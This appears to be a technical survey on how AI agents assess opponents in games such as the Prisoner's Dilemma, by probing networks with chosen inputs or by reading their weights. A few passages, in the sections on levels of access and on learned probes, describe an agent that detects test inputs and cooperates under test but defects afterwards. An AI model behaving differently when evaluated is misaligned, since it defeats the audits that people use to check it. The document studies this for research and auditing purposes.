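# Behavioral Probing and Weight Reading as Ways for Agents to Assess Opponents

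## What an agent can learn about its opponent before it acts

Behavioral probing and weight reading are two ways for one agent to judge another before choosing how to act toward it. An agent that probes runs the other agent's neural network on chosen inputs and looks at the outputs. An agent that reads weights gives the numbers that define the network to a predictor as data. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, point out that game theorists have mostly had human players in mind, and nobody can run a copy of a person to see what they will do. With software agents, this is possible. Below, the assessor is the agent that judges and the opponent is the agent it judges, whether their interests conflict fully or only in part.

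The standard test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs here come from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). The assessor's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessor cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
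| **Assessor defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the players know nothing about each other. If the opponent cooperates, the assessor earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the opponent defects, the assessor earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. An assessor that assigns probability q to cooperation expects 3q from defecting and 3q − 1 from cooperating, so defecting is better by 1 for every q. Defection therefore dominates, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Both players get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

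Better forecasts alone do not solve this problem. An assessor that knew for certain that its opponent would cooperate would defect and collect 3. In the table, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other does. Becoming more likely to cooperate therefore benefits a player only if the opponent's probability of cooperating rises by more than a third as much as the player's own. A single simultaneous move leaves no later round in which to reward or punish, so something else has to link the two choices.

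### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program instead of a move. Each program can read the other, because a program is also a file that another program can open and compare with itself. Tennenholtz's example, the copy-only program, cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise.

If both players submit the copy-only program, the texts match and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the other player's copy-only program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. A pair of programs that can read each other is a program equilibrium when, as here, neither player can gain by switching. Defection still dominates when a player chooses a move against a fixed move, but here the players choose programs, and changing one player's program changes what the other program does.

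The idea is older than its name. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, traces it to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Tennenholtz's general theorem goes beyond the example to cover every outcome that players can reach by mixing their actions and that gives each at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff, which is 0 in this game. For example, a suitable pair of programs can have one player always cooperate and the other cooperate half the time in equilibrium, for payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5. Two programs that ignore their input and defect are also an equilibrium, so reading the opponent's program makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

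The copy-only program is also brittle. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding one comment to the code is enough to turn cooperation into defection, and that a C++ version will defect against a Python version. The problem is worse for neural networks. Reordering a network's hidden neurons changes its list of weights but not its computation, so a copy-only program that compared weights would defect against an opponent that behaves identically in every situation.

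### Policies, weights and signals

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to an action or to action probabilities. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), some of the agents playing a repeated dilemma have a policy of just five numbers: the probability of cooperating in the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. More often the policy is a neural network, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what it computes. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) uses networks for repeated games with 1,218 weights, which is very few by current standards.

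Weights can take the place of source code in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) gives each player a single parameter. A player's probability of cooperating is a smooth, increasing function of its own parameter plus γ times the other player's parameter. The paper calls the game closed-source when γ = 0, since neither player's conduct then depends on the other's parameter, and open-source when γ is above 0. Each player then adjusts its parameter in small steps that raise its own payoff. Starting near even odds of cooperating, the players drift toward defection if γ is below a threshold and toward cooperation if it is above. For the payoffs in the table the threshold is 1/3, the same third as before, because a small rise in a player's parameter lowers its payoff by 1 for each unit of cooperation it adds, while the other player adds γ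 units of cooperation worth 3 each. The result describes the first steps of learning, and the model assumes that each player becomes more likely to cooperate as the other's parameter rises. When the players had to learn that response from scratch, they did not reliably arrive at cooperation.

Real agents will seldom have full information about their opponents. The signal is whatever information the assessor receives, from nothing to the opponent's full weights. Duclaux and colleagues formalize it as a map from each program the opponent might submit to the belief that the assessor's program receives, which is a probability distribution over possible opponents. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, the game reduces to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and agents defect. If the belief always puts full weight on the actual program, the result is Tennenholtz's setting. Knowing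 only that the opponent belongs to the same model family falls between these two cases.

Even very little information about an opponent can be enough to sustain cooperation. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), agents see only one number, a noisy measure of how different their policies are. In one example, each player submits a threshold and cooperates if the reported difference does not exceed it. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both submit a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. If one player then lowers its threshold by a small amount d, its own probability of cooperating falls by 2d, because its threshold is lower and the gap is wider, while the other player's falls by d. With the payoffs above, the player who lowered its threshold gains 2d from cooperating less but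 loses 3d because the other player cooperates less, so it ends up worse off. This works only if both players can trust the reported number, which a mediator might supply.

### Levels of access

The evidence an assessor can get about an opponent depends on its access, which AI auditing research already divides into levels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access, which lets an auditor send inputs and study the outputs, from white-box access, which covers weights, internal activations and the freedom to retrain the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines the levels by what an investigator holds rather than by its institutional role, since the same party may hold different things in different cases. This approach also works well for games, where four levels matter.

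| Level | What the assessor has | Who picks the situations | Can the opponent adapt to the assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | General expectations | Nobody | There is none to adapt to |
| Past play | A record of moves | Chance and earlier players | Yes, by building a reputation |
| Live queries | Outputs from the running opponent | The assessor | Yes, if it recognizes a test |
| Private copy of the weights | The whole network | The assessor | Only through clues in the inputs |

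In a one-shot game, the only record of an opponent's past play comes from its games with others, and that record covers only the situations that happened to arise. How much it leaves out depends on the size of the policy. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* includes a comparison in which the learning agent receives, along with its ordinary observations, its opponent's action probabilities for every possible observation. For an opponent defined by five numbers, those probabilities are the entire policy. Crayton's networks can remember more, and the number of possible histories of opponent moves grows from 15 for up to three rounds, counting the empty history, to 2,047 for up to ten.

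Live queries let the assessor choose the situations, but each query passes through a system that the opponent or its owner controls. An opponent that can tell a test from the real game can cooperate in the test and defect afterwards. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters this strategy only if the opponent cannot distinguish test inputs from real ones.

A private copy removes part of this problem. Kovařík and colleagues imagine Alice, who is considering entrusting her savings to an AI assistant. Bobble, the company that sells it, shares some of its code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox and see whether it would steal from her. Their analysis assumes that the assistant either does not learn that it is in a simulation or cannot react if it does. An assessor with its own copy can satisfy this assumption more easily, because it can test the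 network without the owner knowing and restart it as often as it likes. But the network can still respond to an input that looks artificial.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes an intermediate level of access, called "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider may run any process on the system but may not copy its parameters. An assessor with this access can examine the network's internals, but only on a machine that the host may be able to monitor.

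Full access to an opponent's weights is uncommon and hard to use. If two agents are to take each other's weights as input, at least one of them must process a network no smaller than itself. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* points out that most successes of machine learning have involved models far larger than their inputs. Accordingly, much of the evidence on weight reading comes from large models reading small networks, and we can only guess whether it applies to opponents as large as the assessor.

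### The same weights, used in two ways

An assessor that has an opponent's weights can also run the network on any input, so probing and weight reading differ partly in the access they require and partly in how the assessor uses that access. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of method for analyzing recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Mechanistic methods treat the weights as input data, while functionalist methods only run the network on probe inputs, which are chosen to see how it responds. In the paper's experiments, both kinds of method start from the same file of weights.

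Reading an opponent's weights is like what software analysts call static analysis, which examines a program's code, and probing its behavior is like dynamic analysis, which runs the program. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024) cites the popularity of dynamic analysis for binary code as a reason to expect probing to work on neural networks. An assessor can use either method on Crayton's 1,218-weight policies. It can query a policy for its move after each of a set of histories and fit a state machine to the replies. A state machine is a short list of internal states, with an action for each and rules for moving between them. Or the assessor can give the 1,218 weights to a language model and ask which state machine they implement.

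An assessor that can only query its opponent has to probe it. It collects the outputs into a list, called a fingerprint, and predicts the opponent's behavior from that. An assessor that has the weights can also probe, or it can pass the weights directly to an evaluator, a network trained to make the prediction. Or it can combine the two approaches by running the opponent's network on probe inputs and recording what every layer computes. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) notes that the weights specify the function completely, while a finite set of probes gives its values only at those inputs. Even with the complete specification, the assessor still has to work out what the opponent will do.

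### What the assessor has to predict

To choose a move, an assessor needs to know what its opponent will do against it in the real game. General measures, such as the opponent's average score or how often it cooperates, may not predict this. For example, the copy-only program cooperates when run against its own text, but defects when run against the assessor's text unless the assessor is also a copy. Both outputs are correct, but only the run with the assessor's text is relevant to the assessor's decision.

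Critch's FairBot tries to establish what matters for its decision, which is whether its opponent will cooperate with FairBot itself. It searches for a proof of this, up to a fixed length, and cooperates if it finds one. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) had studied an idealized version of this idea. Hutter's learning agents also respond to a prediction of how the opponent will play against them.

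A purely selfish assessor needs to know both the opponent's action and whether that action would change if the assessor's policy did. An opponent that cooperates with everyone and one that cooperates only with cooperators may act the same way toward a cooperative assessor. But a purely selfish assessor does best to defect against the first, for a payoff of 3, and to cooperate with the second, for a payoff of 2.

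In the real game, the opponent's input includes its own signal about the assessor, so an assessor that tests a private copy of the opponent has to supply that signal, along with some description of the assessor's own policy. If the opponent is also testing a copy of the assessor, each prediction requires another, with no obvious place to stop.

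## Assessing an opponent by its answers to chosen inputs

An assessor can interpret an opponent's fingerprint only by comparing it with the fingerprints of networks whose behavior it already knows. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, developed a way to do this for a different purpose. Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Evaluation Networks*, trained a network to predict a policy's expected return, the average total reward it collects over an episode (one run of a task from start to finish). Measuring the return directly takes many episodes for every policy, and they wanted to search for better policies without running each candidate. Their tasks had no second player, but an assessor can use the method for games too because it does not depend on what the evaluator predicts.

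### The fingerprinting procedure

One test task was Cart Pole, in which a policy receives four numbers describing a cart and a pole and pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The procedure has five steps, and the last two run together.

1. Collect policies and measure them. Harb and colleagues generated 1,000 networks with random weights, ran each for 100 episodes and stored the returns.
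2. Pick K probe inputs. They started from 20 inputs made of random noise.
3. Run every policy on every probe and join the outputs into one vector, the fingerprint. A Cart Pole policy outputs a probability for each of two actions, so 20 probes give 40 numbers.
4. Train the evaluator to predict a policy's returns from its fingerprint.
5. Adjust the probe inputs by the same gradient descent that adjusts the evaluator's weights.

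The evaluator outputs a distribution of returns. Harb and colleagues split the range of observed returns into 41 equal buckets, and the evaluator gives a probability for each. If a share pᵢ of a policy's episodes ended in bucket i and the evaluator gave that bucket probability qᵢ, the loss for that policy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The loss is zero when the two distributions agree. It grows as the evaluator puts less probability where the returns actually fell. Suppose a policy's returns fall half in one bucket and half in another. A prediction of ½ and ½ costs nothing, and a prediction of ¼ and ¾ costs about 0.14. Training minimizes the average loss over all the collected policies:

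min over w and φ of E[ KL( P̂(θ) ‖ ψ(π_θ(φ); w) ) ]

Here θ is a policy's weights, φ is the set of probes, π_θ(φ) is the fingerprint, P̂(θ) is the measured distribution of returns, and ψ is the evaluator with weights w. The single estimate is the sum of each bucket's midpoint multiplied by its probability. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement by Learning to Identify Few But Crucial States* (Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler loss, the squared difference between the predicted and observed returns.

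Training can adjust the probes because neural networks are differentiable, so one can compute how much a small change in any input would change the output. Applying the chain rule through the evaluator and the policy gives the effect of each number in a probe on the loss. Training moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Calculating these effects requires the weights of the policies in the training set. After training, the probes are fixed and the assessor needs only the opponent's outputs, so it can develop probes on networks it owns and use them on an opponent it can only query.

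To use the procedure in a game, the assessor changes step 1 so that it plays each collected policy against a copy of itself and records whether the policy cooperated. If the opponent's policy is five numbers, as in the repeated dilemma described earlier, five probes reveal the whole policy, leaving nothing for the evaluator to infer. For larger policies, the method depends on how well the policy's responses in the probed situations predict its responses in others.

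### Probes as a way of reading weights

Harb and colleagues justify fingerprints with an argument about linear policies. A linear policy with weights θ and a single output computes θ·s, the weighted sum of the numbers in its input s, so running it on K probes gives θ·s₁ to θ·s_K. An evaluator that reads θ directly through a first layer of K hidden units computes θ·w₁ to θ·w_K, where each w is the list of incoming weights of one unit. If each probe equals the incoming weights of the matching unit, the two sets of results are identical. For example, a policy with weights (2, −1) answers the probes (1, 0) and (1, 1) with 2 and 1, and two hidden units with incoming weights (1, 0) and (1, 1) compute the same numbers from the policy's weights. Learning K probes for linear policies is therefore the same problem as learning the first layer of a network that reads weights.

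The Cart Pole results were consistent with the argument. Harb and colleagues discarded every training policy whose expected return was above 30, out of a possible 100, and trained one evaluator on fingerprints and another on raw weights. They then changed the weights of new linear policies in small steps that raised the predicted return. With either evaluator, the policies reached a return of about 70.

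The equivalence no longer holds once a policy has hidden layers, because its output is no longer a weighted sum of its weights. Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* that a fingerprint does not change when neurons are reordered, which defeats a copy-only program, or when weights are rescaled in a way that preserves the outputs. An evaluator that reads raw weights has to learn from examples that such networks behave identically. With multi-layer policies on Cart Pole, fingerprints still led to near-optimal play while raw weights failed, although later comparisons are less one-sided.

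A fingerprint also does not depend on the opponent's architecture, as long as the inputs and outputs have the same format. Faccio and colleagues trained an evaluator on networks with two hidden layers, then used it to improve a linear policy, a type absent from the training data. The linear policy reached a return of 345, compared with 360 for the best network in training. This is useful in games, where an assessor may not know what kind of network it faces.

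### Random, sampled or learned probes

Harb and colleagues consider generating probe inputs as random noise, sampling them from situations that occur in the task, or learning them by gradient descent. They start with random noise and refine it by gradient descent during training.

Learned probes tend to move toward situations in which a policy's choice matters. When Faccio and colleagues trained an evaluator to judge classifiers of handwritten digits, shapes resembling digits appeared in probes that had started as noise. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, one learned probe put the robot on the verge of falling. It failed immediately if it took no action, but a single step chosen by a good policy kept it going for longer. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, training pushed a long run of probe values almost to zero. Those inputs were contact forces that a simulator bug had set to zero,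 so they carried no information about any policy.

The loss does not require probes to be realistic, and two of the five learned for one Hopper experiment represented positions the robot could not be in. This is harmless when testing one's own network, but an opponent could treat an impossible input as a sign that it is being tested.

Learned probes are not always better than random ones either. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* compared the two on small networks that each store one picture of an item of clothing and output the brightness at any point in it. A probe is a point in the picture, and the evaluator has to identify the kind of clothing. The table shows the evaluator's accuracy.

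| Number of probes | Learned directly | Random | From a shared generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 78.4% | 83.2% | 86.1% |
| 128 | 80.8% | 85.6% | 87.7% |

Random points beat directly learned ones here, and on tasks with image classifiers the two performed about equally, even though the random probes there were synthetic pictures that looked nothing like real images. The paper attributes this to directly learned probes overfitting to quirks of the training networks. To counter this, it gives each probe a short code and passes all the codes through one shared generator, a stack of linear layers with no nonlinear steps between them. Sharing the generator forces the probes to have a common structure, and keeping it linear limits their complexity. With the generator, doubling the number of probes added less than two percentage points.

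These networks store or classify images and do not choose actions, so the numbers may not carry over to policies. But overfitting is likely to be worse for an assessor with only a few example opponents to train on, so random probes are a sensible baseline in that case.

### How few probes can be enough

Published work has used from a handful to a few hundred probes. Faccio and colleagues chose 200 for policies of about 70,000 weights, to balance stable training against computation. They trained the policy and evaluator together. In each round, they added noise to the policy's weights, ran the noisy policy for one episode, stored it with its return, updated the evaluator, and then changed the policy's weights in the direction that the evaluator predicted would increase return. With 200 probes, this method reached average returns of 349 in Swimmer, a simulated swimming body with joints, and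 2,969 in Hopper. With only 5 probes, it reached 314 and 2,790. In Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, it needed at least 50 probes to get above 2,000.

A second experiment tested how much of a good policy a few probes could capture. Faccio and colleagues trained an evaluator with 5 probe states on Swimmer, selected 3 of them by hand, and recorded the action a near-optimal policy took in each. They then trained a randomly initialized network to give those 3 actions in those 3 states, with no other information about the task. The new policy had a return of 355, against 364 for the policy it copied. In Hopper, training on 5 state-action pairs produced a policy with a return of 2,200, against 2,450 for the original.

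The behavior of the Swimmer copy shows why this works. When the body is close to one of the probed states, the policy's action is close to the action recorded there. Each action is a pair of numbers, and as the body moves on from the second probed state, one number rises gradually to +1 while the other jumps there directly. The body never comes near the third probed state, but that probe is still essential because it pushes the policy toward positive actions whenever the body is far from the other two. Training on the three pairs does not fully determine the policy's actions in other states, but in Swimmer the actions the network happens to produce there are excellent for swimming.

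This is mainly a finding about the tasks. Infinitely many policies give the same 3 answers, and some of them swim badly, but in the experiment gradient descent from random weights tended to find one that swims well. Faccio and colleagues conclude that some widely used benchmarks may need only a few crucial pairs of state and action. An assessor, however, must rule out the other policies that would have given the same answers. It can do that only if it has good reason to think that its opponent came from a similar training process and behaves similarly on inputs it did not probe. In a repeated dilemma, a policy can switch from permanent cooperation to permanent defection after a single move, so an assessor that guessed its behavior from the nearest probed histories could miss the switch.

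Faccio and colleagues note that their method uses the same probes for every policy, though different policies may need different ones. They suggest generating probes more dynamically or drawing them from the agent's own experience.

### Letting earlier answers determine the next probe

With fixed probes, every opponent receives the same inputs. Herrmann and colleagues built both a fixed version and an interactive one, in which each probe depends on what the opponent has already done. Their opponents are recurrent networks, so a probe is a sequence of inputs whose order matters.

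In the fixed version, each step of the sequence has its own learned vector. A small network turns the vector into a probe input, the opponent processes the input and updates its memory, and a second small network encodes the output. A recurrent network reads the encoded outputs in order and then produces a summary of the opponent. In the interactive version, the recurrent network's output from the previous step replaces the learned vector. Since that output reflects all the answers so far, training can produce a strategy for questioning. By default, 8 sequences run in parallel.

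Herrmann and colleagues trained the system to produce a 16-number summary that another network could use to imitate the opponent. They tested it on two populations of 1,000 small recurrent networks each. Each network in the first population had learned to generate strings from one of 216 languages. The strings contain the letters a, b, c and d in that order, and the differences between the lengths of the runs are fixed within each language. For example, one language contains "abbddd" and "aabbbcdddd", and its strings always have one more b than a, one fewer c than a, and two more d than a. Networks in the second population classified handwritten digits, each trained on digits rotated by a different angle.

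Interactive probing worked better on the languages, with an average imitation loss of 0.015 against 0.023 for fixed probes. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, but only the interactive summaries let the imitator match each original network's performance. On the rotated digits, both versions had a loss of 0.017.

The difference arises because a network trained on one language gives useful answers only while the text so far fits that language, and a fixed probe has to guess a fitting text in advance. An interactive prober can extend the text with whatever letter the opponent predicts next, and so stay within the language until it has seen the length of every run. The probes the system learned were strings from the opponent's own language. Herrmann and colleagues prove that interactive probing needs exponentially fewer queries than fixed probing for some sets of functions, though not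 in the worst case.

A three-round repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has 64 possible histories, since each round has four outcomes. A deterministic opponent can produce only 8 of them, one for each sequence of moves the assessor might make. An assessor that builds the history from the opponent's actual replies stays within those 8. Most histories in a fixed list include moves the opponent would never make.

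Interactive probing is harder to train than fixed probing. One probe sequence was enough in principle, since the best of 15 training runs reached a very low loss regardless of the number of sequences. But many runs did not, and adding sequences made training more reliable. Sequences of 7 letters were too short to learn anything useful, while unnecessarily long ones could destabilize training. Interactive probing also did worse than fixed probing when Herrmann and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and trained the system only to predict the angle of rotation. They suspect that a single label gives too little feedback for learning how to ask questions. An assessor trained only on whether past opponents cooperated would get equally little feedback, so it may do better if it first learns to imitate opponents.

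Herrmann and colleagues expect probing to scale to large models better than reading weights does, because probing does not depend on a network's size or design. They did not test this, since their networks had two layers of 32 units each.

### Opponents unlike the training population

An evaluator learns to interpret answers from the policies in its training data, and it can be badly wrong about other policies. Faccio and colleagues demonstrated this with digit classifiers, treating each one as a policy whose reward rises as its classification error falls. They trained an evaluator with 200 probes, using only classifiers that got at most 12% of digits right, when guessing gets about 10%. Then they took a new classifier and adjusted its weights step by step to raise the evaluator's prediction. The classifier's accuracy climbed to about 65%. The evaluator predicted its performance accurately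 for about 80 steps, after which the predictions became increasingly inaccurate.

The evaluator was still useful for finding improvements after its estimates became unreliable, since this requires only that the prediction rise in the right direction. An assessor deciding whether to cooperate needs the estimate itself to be accurate. The bucket design of Harb and colleagues limits accuracy because the buckets cover only the returns in the training data. The estimate can therefore never exceed the highest return observed there, however good the new policy is.

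Harb and colleagues warn that changing a policy step by step to raise the evaluator's prediction can lead into regions with few training policies. They recommend following several candidates at once, limiting the number of steps and periodically checking that real performance is still improving. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* describes a similar limit. It uses a fingerprint evaluator with 200 probes to train a second network, which outputs the weights of a policy that should achieve a requested return. If the requested return is far above any seen so far, the resulting policy falls outside the training data and can't be relied on to achieve it. The solution is to request 20 more than the best return so far, run the resulting policy and add the result to the data.

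Such checks require actually running the policy, and in a one-shot game that run is the game itself, so the assessor has to get its training population right beforehand. Suppose it trains only on opponents that always cooperate and opponents that always defect. One probe separates them, so the evaluator learns to be confident after one answer. It will be just as confident about an opponent that cooperates in the first round and defects from then on. The mix of policies matters too. In Hopper and Walker, bad policies fall over after a few steps, so early training produces many failures, and Faccio and colleagues had to sample recent policies more often to keep the evaluator from learning mostly about bad ones.

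### Uses since 2024

Most of the work above dates from 2020 to 2024 and uses fingerprints to score policies or describe networks. In *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization*, Griesbach and D'Eramo (2024) used them to let one network act on information about another. The first network learns a task, while the second looks for situations where the first's predictions are most wrong, so that the system collects useful experience. Because the first network keeps changing, the second receives the first's fingerprint (its outputs on 12 learned probes) along with the ordinary observation. In a simulated moon landing, performance dropped when they removed the fingerprint. This is close to assessing an opponent, since the second network chooses actions partly based on the first's outputs. But both networks belong to one learner, and the first has no incentive to hide anything.

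Results from 2025 are mixed. Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions*, ran 4,096 copies of a simulated Ant in parallel and found that an evaluator using 200 learned probes performed worse than one that read the raw weights. Bai, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, had more success with a modernized fingerprint. Their evaluator runs a policy on a small set of learned inputs, records its actions and hidden-layer activations, and feeds both to a transformer. On eight control tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, the system matched or exceeded the best standard method in average return. An earlier benchmark had found this family of evaluators uncompetitive. Bai and colleagues caution that they did not measure how much the fingerprint contributed to their system's performance.

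This design records hidden activations, which requires access to the inside of the network, so an assessor that can only send queries cannot copy it in full. The evaluator also trains continuously on the group of policies it has to judge, which keeps the training population close to its targets. An assessor can do the same for opponents it meets repeatedly or that come from a source it can sample, but not for a network from a developer whose earlier models it has never seen.

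## Assessing an opponent by reading its weights

An assessor that has its opponent's weights can give them directly to an evaluator instead of querying the opponent. The simplest way is to flatten all the weights into one vector, as Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020) did in *Parameter-Based Value Functions*. They trained a network to predict a policy's return from this vector because they wanted one value function that covers many policies. An ordinary value function estimates future reward for a single policy, and as that policy changes, training overwrites what the function had learned about earlier versions.

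### Predicting return from the full list of weights

The quantity to predict is

V(θ) = E[ V(s, θ) ] = J(π_θ), with s drawn from the starting states.

Here θ is the policy's weights, V(s, θ) is the policy's expected return from state s onward, and J(π_θ) is its expected return over a whole episode. A network V_w, with its own weights w, learns to approximate V(θ). The training loop, which the later fingerprint experiments on Swimmer and Hopper reused, stores each noisy policy's weights θ with the return r from its episode, adjusts w to reduce the squared error (r − V_w(θ))², and then moves the policy's weights in the direction that raises V_w(θ). An assessor can skip the last step, and it would collect games against varied opponents instead of episodes from one noisy policy. V_w can also take a state as input, which lets it learn from single steps instead of whole episodes and give credit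 for a good action in a bad episode.

The evaluator could be used to improve policies it had not seen in training. In Swimmer, Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber stopped training after about 100 episodes, froze the evaluator, and created five new policies with random weights. They improved these policies by following the evaluator's predictions, without running them. The new policies reached an average return of 297, while the best policy in training had reached 225. In a harder test, the evaluator learned from a fixed recording in which the policy changed every 200 steps, so no policy in it finished an episode. New policies trained against this evaluator reached 237, compared with 58 for the best policy in the recording, though further training lowered this to 167.

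All of those policies were linear. When the policies had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the experiment with new random policies worked only in the simplest environments. In Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target, every version of the method failed, while a standard algorithm learned the task quickly. *Parameter-Based Value Functions* attributes the general weakness to the curse of dimensionality. Each extra weight adds a dimension to the space of possible policies, so a fixed number of stored examples covers less of it. The paper suggests fingerprints as one remedy.

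### Why identical policies can look different

Even a small network can be hard to assess from its weights, because different weights can produce the same behavior. Suppose an opponent receives x = 1 if the assessor cooperated in the last round and x = −1 if the assessor defected. Each of the opponent's two hidden neurons multiplies x by an incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight. The output is the sum of the two neurons' results, and the opponent cooperates when it is positive. With incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, −1), the output equals x, so the opponent copies the assessor's last move. Listing the two neurons in the opposite order changes both pairs of weights to (−1, 1), so every weight is different but the opponent behaves the same way.

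A layer of 64 hidden neurons can be arranged in 64! orders, or about 10⁸⁹, without changing the policy's behavior, so the same policy can have many different sets of weights. Linear policies have no hidden neurons and so avoid this problem, which may be part of why they gave the best results in 2020. The problem is also less visible within a training run, because each policy is a small change from the previous one and its neurons mostly stay in the same order. An assessor that meets opponents from separate training runs can't rely on that consistency.

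### Other designs for the evaluator

Herrmann and colleagues set out the main alternatives in their work on recurrent networks. The simplest is to give the evaluator only summary statistics for each weight matrix: the mean, the standard deviation and five quantiles (the minimum, the maximum and three points between). Reordering neurons leaves these numbers unchanged, but so do many alterations that change what the network does. For example, swapping only the two-neuron opponent's outgoing weights gives it incoming weights of (1, −1) and outgoing weights of (−1, 1). Its output is now −x, so it cooperates after the assessor defects and defects after the assessor cooperates. Both matrices have the same statistics as before, so an evaluator that sees only those statistics can't tell the altered opponent from the original.

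Another design represents each neuron by its row of weights and its bias, and passes the sequence of neurons to a transformer. Attention lets the evaluator compare neurons, and no information is lost. But the evaluator adds a learned label to each position in the sequence to keep track of which weights belong to which neuron, so the order of the neurons affects the result again.

In 2023, Navon and colleagues proposed a solution to this called DWSNet, and Zhou and colleagues proposed a closely related one called neural functionals. Each layer of such an evaluator keeps a short list of features for every weight in the opponent and updates them by a rule that treats all hidden neurons alike. If the opponent's neurons change places, the features change places in the same way. A final step pools the features over all the weights, so the result doesn't depend on the neurons' order. The evaluator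 therefore ignores exactly the reorderings that leave behavior unchanged, and it can still distinguish the copying opponent from the reversing one.

Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, developed a hybrid of probing and weight reading that they call ProbeX. It multiplies one hidden weight matrix by a set of learned vectors. The vectors act like probe inputs, except that they enter in the middle of the network and the rest of the network does not run. The prediction is

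y = T Σₗ Mₗ σ(Vᵀ Xᵀ uₗ)

where X is the weight matrix and uₗ is one of the learned vectors. V shrinks each response to a short list of numbers, σ sets the negative ones to zero, Mₗ is a small matrix for that particular vector, and T turns the sum into a prediction. Most of the saving comes from sharing V among all the vectors. An evaluator that gives every entry of X its own parameter needed 282 million parameters to cover four families of image classifiers, while ProbeX needed 9.2 million. The task was to say which 50 of 100 image categories each classifier had learned. ProbeX was right 80% of the time and the larger evaluator 66%, against 50% for guessing.

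The table compares the five designs, where N is the number of hidden neurons in the opponent. The entries come from Herrmann and colleagues, except those for ProbeX, which follow from its formula.

| Design | Does neuron order affect the result? | Can it represent any function of the weights? | Evaluator's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened weights | Yes | Yes, if large enough | Grow with N² |
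| Layer statistics | No | No | Constant |
| Transformer over neurons | Yes | Yes | Grow with N |
| DWSNet | No | Yes, if the function ignores neuron order | Constant |
| ProbeX | Yes | No | Grow with N |

The third column describes what an evaluator could represent with ideal training. Although the last column lists a constant number of parameters for DWSNet, its computation still grows with the number of weights it has to process.

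ProbeX is sensitive to neuron order, but it works because Horwitz and colleagues apply it only to related networks. They trained 500 small classifiers from a shared starting point, a network with one pass of pre-training, and another 500 from separate random weights. A linear evaluator predicted which categories each classifier had learned, with an accuracy of 0.844 on the related networks and 0.502, no better than guessing, on the unrelated ones. Adding networks from other families to the training set lowered accuracy on the original family to between 0.69 and 0.75. Horwitz and colleagues therefore train a separate evaluator for each family, which takes under ten minutes on a small graphics processor, and assign each new network to the family whose weights are closest.

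An assessor may therefore be able to read the weights of an opponent fine-tuned from a known public model, provided it can collect or make many models from the same family whose behavior it knows. This situation is common, since 20 families account for half of the roughly 250,000 public models that Horwitz and colleagues examined. An opponent from a new family requires a new evaluator and a new set of examples.

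### Reading the weights of language models

According to *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), most evaluators that respect neuron order have not gone beyond networks with tens of thousands of parameters. The largest network in the work it surveys had about 111 million, and the evaluator had to sample 5% of the connections and took more than ten seconds for each prediction. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) adds that many of these evaluators accept only one fixed architecture and that training them takes more resources as the networks they read get larger. It therefore looks for designs that can train on small networks and then evaluate large ones. An assessor would want such designs too, because small opponents are easy to produce in bulk.

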